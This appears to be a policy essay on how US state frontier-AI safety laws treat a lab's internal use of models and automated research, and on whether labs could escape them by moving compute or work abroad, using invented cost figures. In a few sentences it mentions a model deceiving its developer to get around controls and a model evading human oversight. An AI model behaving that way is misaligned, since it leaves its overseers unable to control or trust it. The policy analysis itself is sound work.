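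The American laws do better because they mention internal use directly. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively internally." The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* says that the duty to assess internal use adds to what companies must do to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that large developers must also send the state any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

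One part of the template does depend on release. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which means making the model available to a third party. Letting an outside group test the model doesn't count. The public might therefore never learn that an internal research model existed, although the state would receive a confidential summary of any assessment of the model's risks.

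New York's scope clause leaves a larger gap because it applies to one model at a time. Suppose a lab sells one model in Manhattan and uses its unreleased successor only in California and Texas. It would owe New York reports about the first model but arguably not about the successor. For now, a lab with a big New York office would find it hard to keep the successor out of the state. If engineers there help build it, the lab is developing it partly in New York. The law might apply even if they only use the model, since "operating" could include sending it instructions from a desk in Manhattan. The state's Department of Financial Services could settle that point, since it has broad power to write rules under the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

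If agents did most of the engineering, the lab could keep its New York staff away from the unreleased model with little disruption. Automation would then make it easier for the lab to avoid a safety law without relocating anyone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* advises companies that do business in New York and develop foundation models to check whether they qualify as frontier developers. But doing business there may not be enough to bring a particular unreleased model under the act.

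Because of the revenue threshold, a well-funded startup that sold nothing could train a frontier model and use it to do research without owing any of the three states an assessment of internal use, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. A company like Anthropic would have to give up control of its research to get the same treatment. Moving the research into a subsidiary wouldn't be enough, because the laws count the revenue of affiliates under common control.

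Even under the incident rules, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a lab might not have to report the theft of a model that could do much of the lab's research. The rules are better suited to misbehaving research agents. It is an incident if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

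The laws also depend on people inside the lab to notice and report problems. California protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If AI agents took over their work, fewer people would have that protection and fewer would know what the agents were doing. People at Anthropic already see very few of the agents' transcripts.

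Illinois partly makes up for this with outside auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires annual independent audits. Under the engrossed bill, auditors check whether the company complies with its duties, including those on internal use, and the company must give them unredacted versions of what it publishes. The auditors' right to see documents doesn't depend on where the chips are, so moving a research project to Finland wouldn't by itself stop them from asking about it.

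None of the three laws requires a lab to get a regulator's approval before it trains or uses a model, and the penalties are small. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois. Labs that spend billions of dollars a year on compute therefore have little financial reason to move to avoid these laws, or to go to court over how far they apply.

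### Regulating the company instead of the model

A training-compute threshold may also become a poor guide to which models are dangerous, and automated research could speed that up. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of a lab that uses a regulated model to discover a better architecture, then uses that architecture to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the new model because a regulated one helped invent it, and whether the answer changes if people did half the inventing. The same questions would then arise about whatever the new model discovers.

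Suppose a lab trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the American threshold. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, in roughly a year and a half the lab could train an equally capable model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Its largest models would probably still be over the threshold, but the agents doing much of its research might not be. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that many small models working together could be as dangerous as one large one.

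Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the company that develops the AI. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Regulators would then look at the developer's activities as a whole, including how it uses models internally, protects algorithmic secrets and vets employees. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, can focus on the product because what a maker does after shipping a drug usually doesn't make that drug more dangerous.

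A spending trigger suits automated research well, because a lab that replaced its researchers with agents would cut its payroll but still pay for compute. Anthropic's spending on research compute alone would put it far over the threshold. A trigger based on the number of researchers would stop covering a lab as it automated.

But a breakaway group with a copy of a capable model might stay under the limit. At an invented price of $3 per chip per hour, renting 5,000 chips would cost about $130 million a year. Lowering the limit would cover such a group, but it would also cover many smaller companies, an outcome Ball and Ramakrishnan want to avoid. They don't argue that entity-based rules should replace all others.

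The proposal is clearer about which activities a law would cover than about which companies. Its sample wording doesn't mention territory, so lawmakers would have to specify what connection to the United States brings a company under the law. If the law applied to companies based there, a lab could try to relocate. If it applied to companies that do business there, and covered everything those companies and their affiliates do anywhere, a lab would have to give up its American customers to escape it.

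The three state laws already partly regulate the company rather than the model. They use the compute that went into a model to decide who is a frontier developer, then impose duties on the company's safety practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention this kind of mixture as a possibility. Adding a spending test as an alternative to the revenue test would extend the laws to a rich lab that sells nothing.

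### Asking cloud providers to check

Unlike regulators, the company that runs a data center can see a little of what happens inside it. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that compute providers secure the models on their machines, keep records of who uses how much compute, verify what customers report, and cut off customers who break the rules. Airlines and banks already do something similar when they check identities and refuse passengers or payments.

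If the law bound Amazon wherever it operated, a lab couldn't escape it by switching from an Amazon site in Indiana to one in Malaysia. It would have to find a provider the law didn't bind. The proposal also covers labs that run their own data centers, so a company couldn't avoid the duties by calling its computing internal.

Cloud providers can probably use billing records and basic hardware performance data to tell a large training run from inference and measure how much compute each uses. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they can't verify which data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data.

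Automated research falls into that blind spot because agents designing the next model run inference, just as agents answering customers' emails do. A provider could record both without knowing which was which. The provider could still check a lab's own reports for gaps. If a lab told regulators that agents used 5% of its chips for research, but customers accounted for only half of its inference, someone could ask what the rest was for.

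According to the proposal, its success depends on several countries adopting it, since AI work could otherwise move to places with weaker oversight. Automated research would be among the easiest work to move. American regulators would have an advantage as long as American companies own so many of the chips, but the United States has backed away from the idea. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that had started to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs.

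### When rules spread across borders

A government can sometimes influence companies abroad without an international agreement. In *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence*, Josephson estimates how likely three kinds of Californian rule are to change what companies do elsewhere. The estimates are judgments made before California passed SB 53.

| Kind of rule | Chance that companies follow it outside California |
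|---|---|
| Safety features for models trained on Californians' personal data | About 80% |
| Safety features for models above a training-compute threshold | About 20% |
| Risk-based rules like those the EU had proposed | About 80% |

Josephson uses five conditions from Anu Bradford's book *The Brussels Effect*. The market must be large, and the government must be both able and willing to enforce strict rules. Companies must be unable to avoid the rule by moving the thing it regulates, and making one version of the product must be cheaper than making two. Rules on personal data fit these conditions well because a developer can hardly tell which of its training data came from Californians, and building a second model without that data would be expensive.

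Josephson gives two reasons why compute thresholds do badly. First, a developer can fork a model by saving a copy before training reaches the threshold, selling that copy in California and training another copy further for everyone else. Second, the public lacks the will to regulate large models, though this objection is weaker now that three states have done so. Forking is still possible, and it would suit a lab that automates its research, because the lab could sell the weaker copy everywhere and keep the stronger one to do the research.

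New York and Illinois adopted California's template by passing laws of their own, whereas Josephson's estimates cover only what companies do voluntarily where no such law applies. The estimates also depend on market access, so even the 80% figures have little bearing on a model that nobody outside the lab buys. Bradford similarly argues that the EU has struggled to export human rights because it can't stop abuses at the border as it can a faulty product.

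The effect of avoidance depends on how governments respond. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game in which governments and companies take turns. A government decides whether to regulate, and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by applying its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. Companies can then comply or leave the market, as Google did in China.

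In that model, leaving hurts a company because it loses its customers, but a lab that moved only its internal research would keep them. This counts as evasion in the model, and it could be hard to detect, so a government might tolerate it without deciding to. To penalize the lab, the government would have to link the hidden research to the lab's sales.

Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *AI regulation*, describe a trade-off between arbitrage, when countries' rules leave gaps, and fragmentation, when each country insists on its own rules. They expect "strategic fragmentation", in which countries keep control of matters such as compute and training data but cooperate where they gain from it. They think harmonization is most likely among groups of countries with similar interests, and that a worldwide Brussels Effect is unlikely in the short to medium term.

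A club of countries could be enough to regulate frontier AI, since few countries have much of the compute, but the United States would have to be a member. Lancieri and colleagues saw American policy in 2025 as an effort to attract companies with weaker rules. An American lab could avoid European rules on internal research by keeping that research in the United States.

### A duty to prove safety before training

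A duty to prove safety would give labs a much stronger reason to look for gaps than any of the four laws does, so whether it worked would depend on what triggered it. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, such a duty cost a lab $3.7 billion on a project worth $10 billion. Suppose the lab could run the project on rented chips abroad for an extra $500 million. If the duty covered only training inside the country, the lab would save $3.2 billion by moving the project abroad.

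Now suppose the duty covers every training run, anywhere, by any company that sells AI in the country, and that losing the country's customers would cost the lab $20 billion. Avoiding the duty would then cost $20.5 billion. The lab would do better to stay and try to pass, because even certain rejection would cost it only about $10 billion, the value of the project.

This works less well for the most valuable projects. If the lab thought the project was worth $100 billion and everything else stayed the same, the duty would cost it about $30.7 billion, and it would lose less by giving up the customers. Labs that expect automated research to put them far ahead of their rivals might well value a project that highly. The threat of losing a market is therefore weakest when a lab believes it is close to a breakthrough, which is also when a regulator would most want to see the evidence. The lab would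 still need chips and permission to take its work abroad, and the US government could make both hard to get.

Lawmakers would also have to define a training run. A duty that applied only to final training runs would miss the experiments, which use more of a lab's compute. Agents could divide a large project into many runs below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that future models may keep learning while they work. Training such a model would have no clear end, and lawmakers would have to specify how much learning requires a new safety case.

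For automated research, it may be better to require proof of safety before a lab uses a model than before it trains one. The state laws already require large developers to describe how they review the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. A stricter law could require them to show a regulator that this use is safe enough before it starts. It would apply to a research agent that the lab never intended to sell, and the lab couldn't avoid it by dividing up the training. But it would come too late for dangers that arise during training, so a regulator worried about those would need to require proof before training as well.

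A single state would struggle to impose this on work done elsewhere, because a California law governing training in Texas would invite a constitutional challenge. Congress could impose it nationwide and override the state laws at the same time. The EU could make it a condition of selling in Europe, though it would depend on American documents and auditors to learn what happened at a site in Texas. A lab would answer only to its host country if it had no customers in the US or the EU and used chips from a provider that neither could reach. OpenAI and Anthropic are far from that position, since both sell widely and rely on American cloud companies.

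## Would a threat to leave become more credible?

A lab can weaken a safety law just by threatening to leave, if lawmakers soften the law to keep the lab. The threat is credible when the lab would lose less by leaving than by obeying the law. But officials with a lot to lose may give in to a threat they only half believe. If a state expects a lab's departure to cost it $5 billion (an invented figure), even a 10% chance of departure is an expected loss of $500 million.

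### What OpenAI said, and what it did

OpenAI has made the best-known threat. On May 24, 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would try to comply with the EU's draft AI Act but would "cease operating" in the EU if it couldn't (Perrigo 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He objected that the draft might classify ChatGPT and GPT-4 as "high risk", which would add safety requirements, and said there were technical limits to what OpenAI could do.

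Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reports that in the meantime Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, had said that Europe's rules were not open to bargaining. The Decoder (2023) argued that OpenAI had never planned to give up a market of more than 500 million customers to Google.

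The law did move towards OpenAI's position in places. Documents obtained by TIME show that the company proposed several amendments that later appeared in the text the European Parliament approved in June 2023. But that lobbying took place in 2022, before the threat, so it doesn't show that the threat worked. By August 2025, OpenAI (2025) was telling California that it had been the first American AI company to announce it would sign the Act's code of practice.

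Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from the EU, not to relocate the company. OpenAI's researchers were already outside the EU, and leaving would have meant giving up European sales. Automating research doesn't reduce that loss, because agents can't replace lost customers.

In August 2024, OpenAI (2024) wrote to California state senator Scott Wiener to oppose SB 1047, his AI safety bill. OpenAI mainly argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It also predicted that the bill would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state", and quoted US Representative Zoe Lofgren, who saw a risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in California. OpenAI didn't say that it would leave the state itself.

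Senator Scott Wiener called this a tired argument because the bill would cover companies that served Californians wherever they were based (Fortune, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it anyway (Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*). It's hard to say how much the warning mattered, since Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress had also urged a veto. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco. In August 2026 it even asked California to add rules to that law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

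If automation meant a lab needed few engineers, a warning like the one in 2024, that engineers would leave California, would put little pressure on the state. The lab could more plausibly threaten to move its headquarters, but California would lose fewer jobs if it did. Texas would still stand to lose data centers if a lab left.

OpenAI's later warnings were mostly about other companies gaining from regulatory arbitrage. Meyer (2025), in *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules*, reports that in March 2025 OpenAI also cited China as a reason to exempt it from state AI bills. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies, though he praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois for following a common pattern. In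 September, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked Congress for mandatory safety rules that avoid "driving innovation overseas". Waiting to see whether OpenAI itself moves would not test a warning like this.

That September statement also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously lobbied against, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Critics close to the White House suspected that the big labs wanted rules that would raise costs for smaller competitors. OpenAI stayed in California, but under laws that mainly require documents, reports and audits. Its record is therefore little evidence of what it would do if a government made it prove a model safe before using it.

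### Should lawmakers give way?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that they shouldn't. It gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the belief that a country must drop safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that all three benefits people expect from doing so are illusory:

- A lasting lead. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed soon loses what it gained.
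- Faster innovation. Clear rules reduce uncertainty, companies say that good governance streamlines their work, and investment flows toward regulated markets.
- National security. Weaker oversight makes dangerous capabilities easier for adversaries to get, and competitive pressure makes it harder to keep very advanced systems under control.

The evidence on innovation comes largely from environmental regulation. One review the article cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness, which fits the early evidence from European aluminium. But factory owners usually know how to meet a pollution limit, while a lab may have no known way to prove that a frontier model is safe, in which case clear rules would not help it.

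Labs could also use the point about short leads in their own favor. If a rival is only a few months behind, a year-long safety review would let it take the lead. And if AI speeds up AI research enough, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking. Speed would then matter more than it has so far, although on the rough estimates by Cunningham and colleagues, current systems don't yet make progress self-sustaining.

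The article is about whether deregulation makes countries safer. A lab could profit from weaker rules even if they don't make the country safer. So the article gives lawmakers good reasons to resist a threat to leave, but it doesn't show that the threat is empty.

### When leaving would pay

The earlier example gave the cost of staying under a duty to prove safety as c + (1 − p)V + pD: the paperwork, the risk of losing the project, and the expected cost of waiting for approval. It lumped the cost of moving into a single number, M. Splitting M up gives a decision rule. A lab gains by leaving if

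cost of staying > people + compute + finance + penalties + delay.

This is a simplification, because the terms overlap. Losing chips, for example, also causes delay.

The first term on the right is the only one that automation clearly lowers. In the earlier example, moving the research staff cost $2.4 billion for a lab of 3,000 and $240 million for one of 300, though refusals by particular people would hurt the smaller lab more.

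Automation raises the compute term, because an automated lab loses more of its research when it loses chips. Contracts can also make leaving more expensive. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), large data centers in Ohio must pay for at least 85% of their contracted power capacity for up to twelve years, even if they use less. A lab that left Ohio might still have to cover those payments through its lease.

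The finance term, which includes both investors and customers, probably rises too, because a lab that spends on chips instead of salaries needs more outside money. Automation changes the penalties little, since they depend on the law and on how determined the government is. The delay term rises when research speeds up, because the lab loses more progress for each month away.

But automation also changes what a lab gains and loses by staying. Agents can write much of the paperwork, which lowers c. V goes up if the project could help build the next generation of models, and D goes up because a pause sets the lab back further when research is moving fast. The chance of approval, p, could fall if regulators doubt that anyone understands what thousands of research agents are doing. A strict rule would then give the lab more reason to leave, even though leaving would also have become more expensive.

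### What a year's interruption costs

One measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every d months, an interruption of m months sets a lab back m/d doublings. A one-year interruption would set it back 12/4 = 3 doublings if the doubling time is four months, or 12/7 (about 1.7) if it is seven.

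Suppose a lab and its rivals all have agents that can handle eight-hour tasks, and the lab spends the next year moving and makes no progress on its agents. By the end of that year, its rivals' agents can handle 64-hour tasks at the faster rate, or 26-hour tasks at the slower one, while its own can still handle only eight-hour tasks.

That comparison is too harsh if the lab can catch up by copying. Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the best closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. If that gap held, a lab that reopened after a year could start from one of those models and be roughly one doubling behind instead of three. It would no longer be the leader its investors had paid for, but it could stay in business.

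A safety review also causes delay. In a six-month wait, a lab would lose 1.5 doublings at the faster rate of progress and about 0.9 at the slower one. If lost time outweighs every other consideration, the rate doesn't affect the lab's choice, which depends only on whether the review or the move would take longer. Even in the fastest countries, a new data center takes nearly two years from approval to first operation, so a lab with no compute abroad and no way to rent enough would stay for any shorter review.

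While progress is fast, the time lost in moving can keep a lab from leaving over rules that slow it down. It would not keep a lab from leaving over a permanent ban, since a lab that will never get approval loses nothing by waiting for chips somewhere else. The delay also matters less if the lab opens the new site before it closes the old one. Once progress slows, losing a year would do less harm, so weaker rules or cheaper power elsewhere would be stronger reasons to move.

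### Work can leave while the lab stays

A safety rule could lose much of its effect without any lab carrying out a threat to move its headquarters out of San Francisco. A lab could build its next data centers abroad or give a risky project to a foreign affiliate. A foreign rival could win customers while American labs waited for approval, or an American cloud company could sell access to a Chinese open-weight model instead of training its own.

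This is the same problem as carbon leakage, and a little arithmetic shows when it would defeat a rule. Let λ be the share of the risky work stopped at home that reappears somewhere else, and r the danger of that work abroad relative to its danger at home. The rule then removes

1 − λr

of the risk it was meant to remove. If 30% of the work reappears and is twice as dangerous there, the rule still removes 40% of the risk. At that level of leakage, the rule would do more harm than good only if the work became more than 3.3 times as dangerous by moving. No source used here measures λ or r for frontier AI, so the formula shows what opponents of a rule would need to prove, not whether they are right.

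Work counts as leakage only if it moved abroad or grew there because of an American rule. An experiment that a Chinese lab would have run anyway doesn't count. Some loss of business to foreign companies might also be worth accepting to avoid a serious accident.

The evidence that taxes move computing is thin. Faivre and Cen warn that taxing electricity or water could lead AI companies to seek out low-tax jurisdictions and move computation offshore, but they did not measure this effect. Virginia may offer a test, since its lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centers' electricity use.

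By a rough estimate, a tax on electricity alone would probably have little effect on frontier training. In the earlier Abilene example, computing equipment used about $360 million of electricity a year, and an idle month wasted about $520 million of capital. A 10% electricity tax would cost $36 million a year, about as much as two idle days. A 10% tax on everything, including chips and buildings, would cost about $656 million a year, more than an idle month. A lab could well put its next site elsewhere to avoid that, especially a site for research agents.

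In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, state tax incentives affect a data center's finances almost as much as a six-month delay does, which supports the same conclusion. But the model doesn't show where companies went after a tax changed.

### Three cases

How much automation adds to the credibility of a threat depends on where the lab's compute already is. Consider a harsh rule that stops a lab's research for a year, with these invented figures:

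- Under partial automation, the lab has 3,000 research staff, and its research is worth $30 billion a year.
- Under near-full automation, it has 300, and its research is worth $60 billion a year because agents have doubled the pace.
- If the lab leaves, it loses the use of its American chips and needs a year to replace them.
- If half its compute is already abroad, that half keeps running and does half the research.

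| Case | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, all compute in the US | $30 billion | $32.4 billion |
| Near-full automation, all compute in the US | $60 billion | $60.2 billion |
| Near-full automation, half the compute abroad, rule covers all the lab's work while it is based in the US | $60 billion | $30.2 billion |
| Near-full automation, half the compute abroad, rule covers only work done in the US | $30 billion | $30.2 billion |

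With all its compute in the United States, the lab loses a year of research whether it stays or leaves, so moving only adds expense. Automation saves it more than $2 billion on moving people, but that hardly matters compared with the lost year.

The answer changes if the lab has compute abroad. If the rule applies to the company wherever it works, leaving saves the lab almost $30 billion, but lost finance, lost customers and penalties could easily cost it more than that, especially if the president blocked the departing lab's money and chips, as Redwood Research expects. If the rule covers only work done on American soil, the lab has no reason to leave, because it can keep its headquarters in the United States and do the research at its foreign sites.

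A rule triggered by American sales would again be harder to avoid. A ban lasting more than a year would make leaving more attractive in every row of the table, as long as the lab could get new chips.

The ratings below are judgments based on these arguments, and they assume a strict duty to prove safety.

| Case | The whole company leaves | New compute drifts abroad | Risky work shifts to an affiliate or a foreign rival |
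|---|---|---|---|
| Partial automation, compute in the US | Very low | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Near-full automation, compute in the US | Low | Moderate to high | Moderate |
| Near-full automation, much compute abroad | Low to moderate | High | High |

Under partial automation, the lab still depends on its researchers and its American chips, so its threat to move the whole company is barely credible. New compute could go abroad anyway, mainly because of slow grid connections and local opposition. A foreign affiliate would need researchers to direct its work and would have few chips. A foreign rival could still gain while the American lab waited.

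Near-full automation makes the staff much easier to move, but a lab with all its chips in the United States would still have nowhere to run its agents if it left. It would have a stronger reason to build its next sites abroad, because more compute would mean more research and it wouldn't need to send many people. This shift could happen quickly. The lab in the earlier example had up to 47% of its compute abroad after three years. The US government could stop this by refusing licenses, so the rating depends a lot on whether it wants to.

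Once much of the lab's compute is abroad, the lab could shift risky work by assigning it to a foreign affiliate whose agents run on chips already there. It wouldn't have to ship any chips or relocate any researchers. Whether a safety law still applied would depend on what triggers the law. The lab's threat to leave would also become more credible, though the lab may never need to make that threat.

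Work shifting to a foreign rival is a separate problem, because the American lab doesn't control the rival and may lose the most from the shift. The size of the risk depends on the rival's own chips and talent, and on how much it relies on copying American models. If it relies on them heavily, a pause at the American labs would slow the rival too. But a year-long review would put the rival about eight months ahead if it can progress without copying and really is only four months behind.
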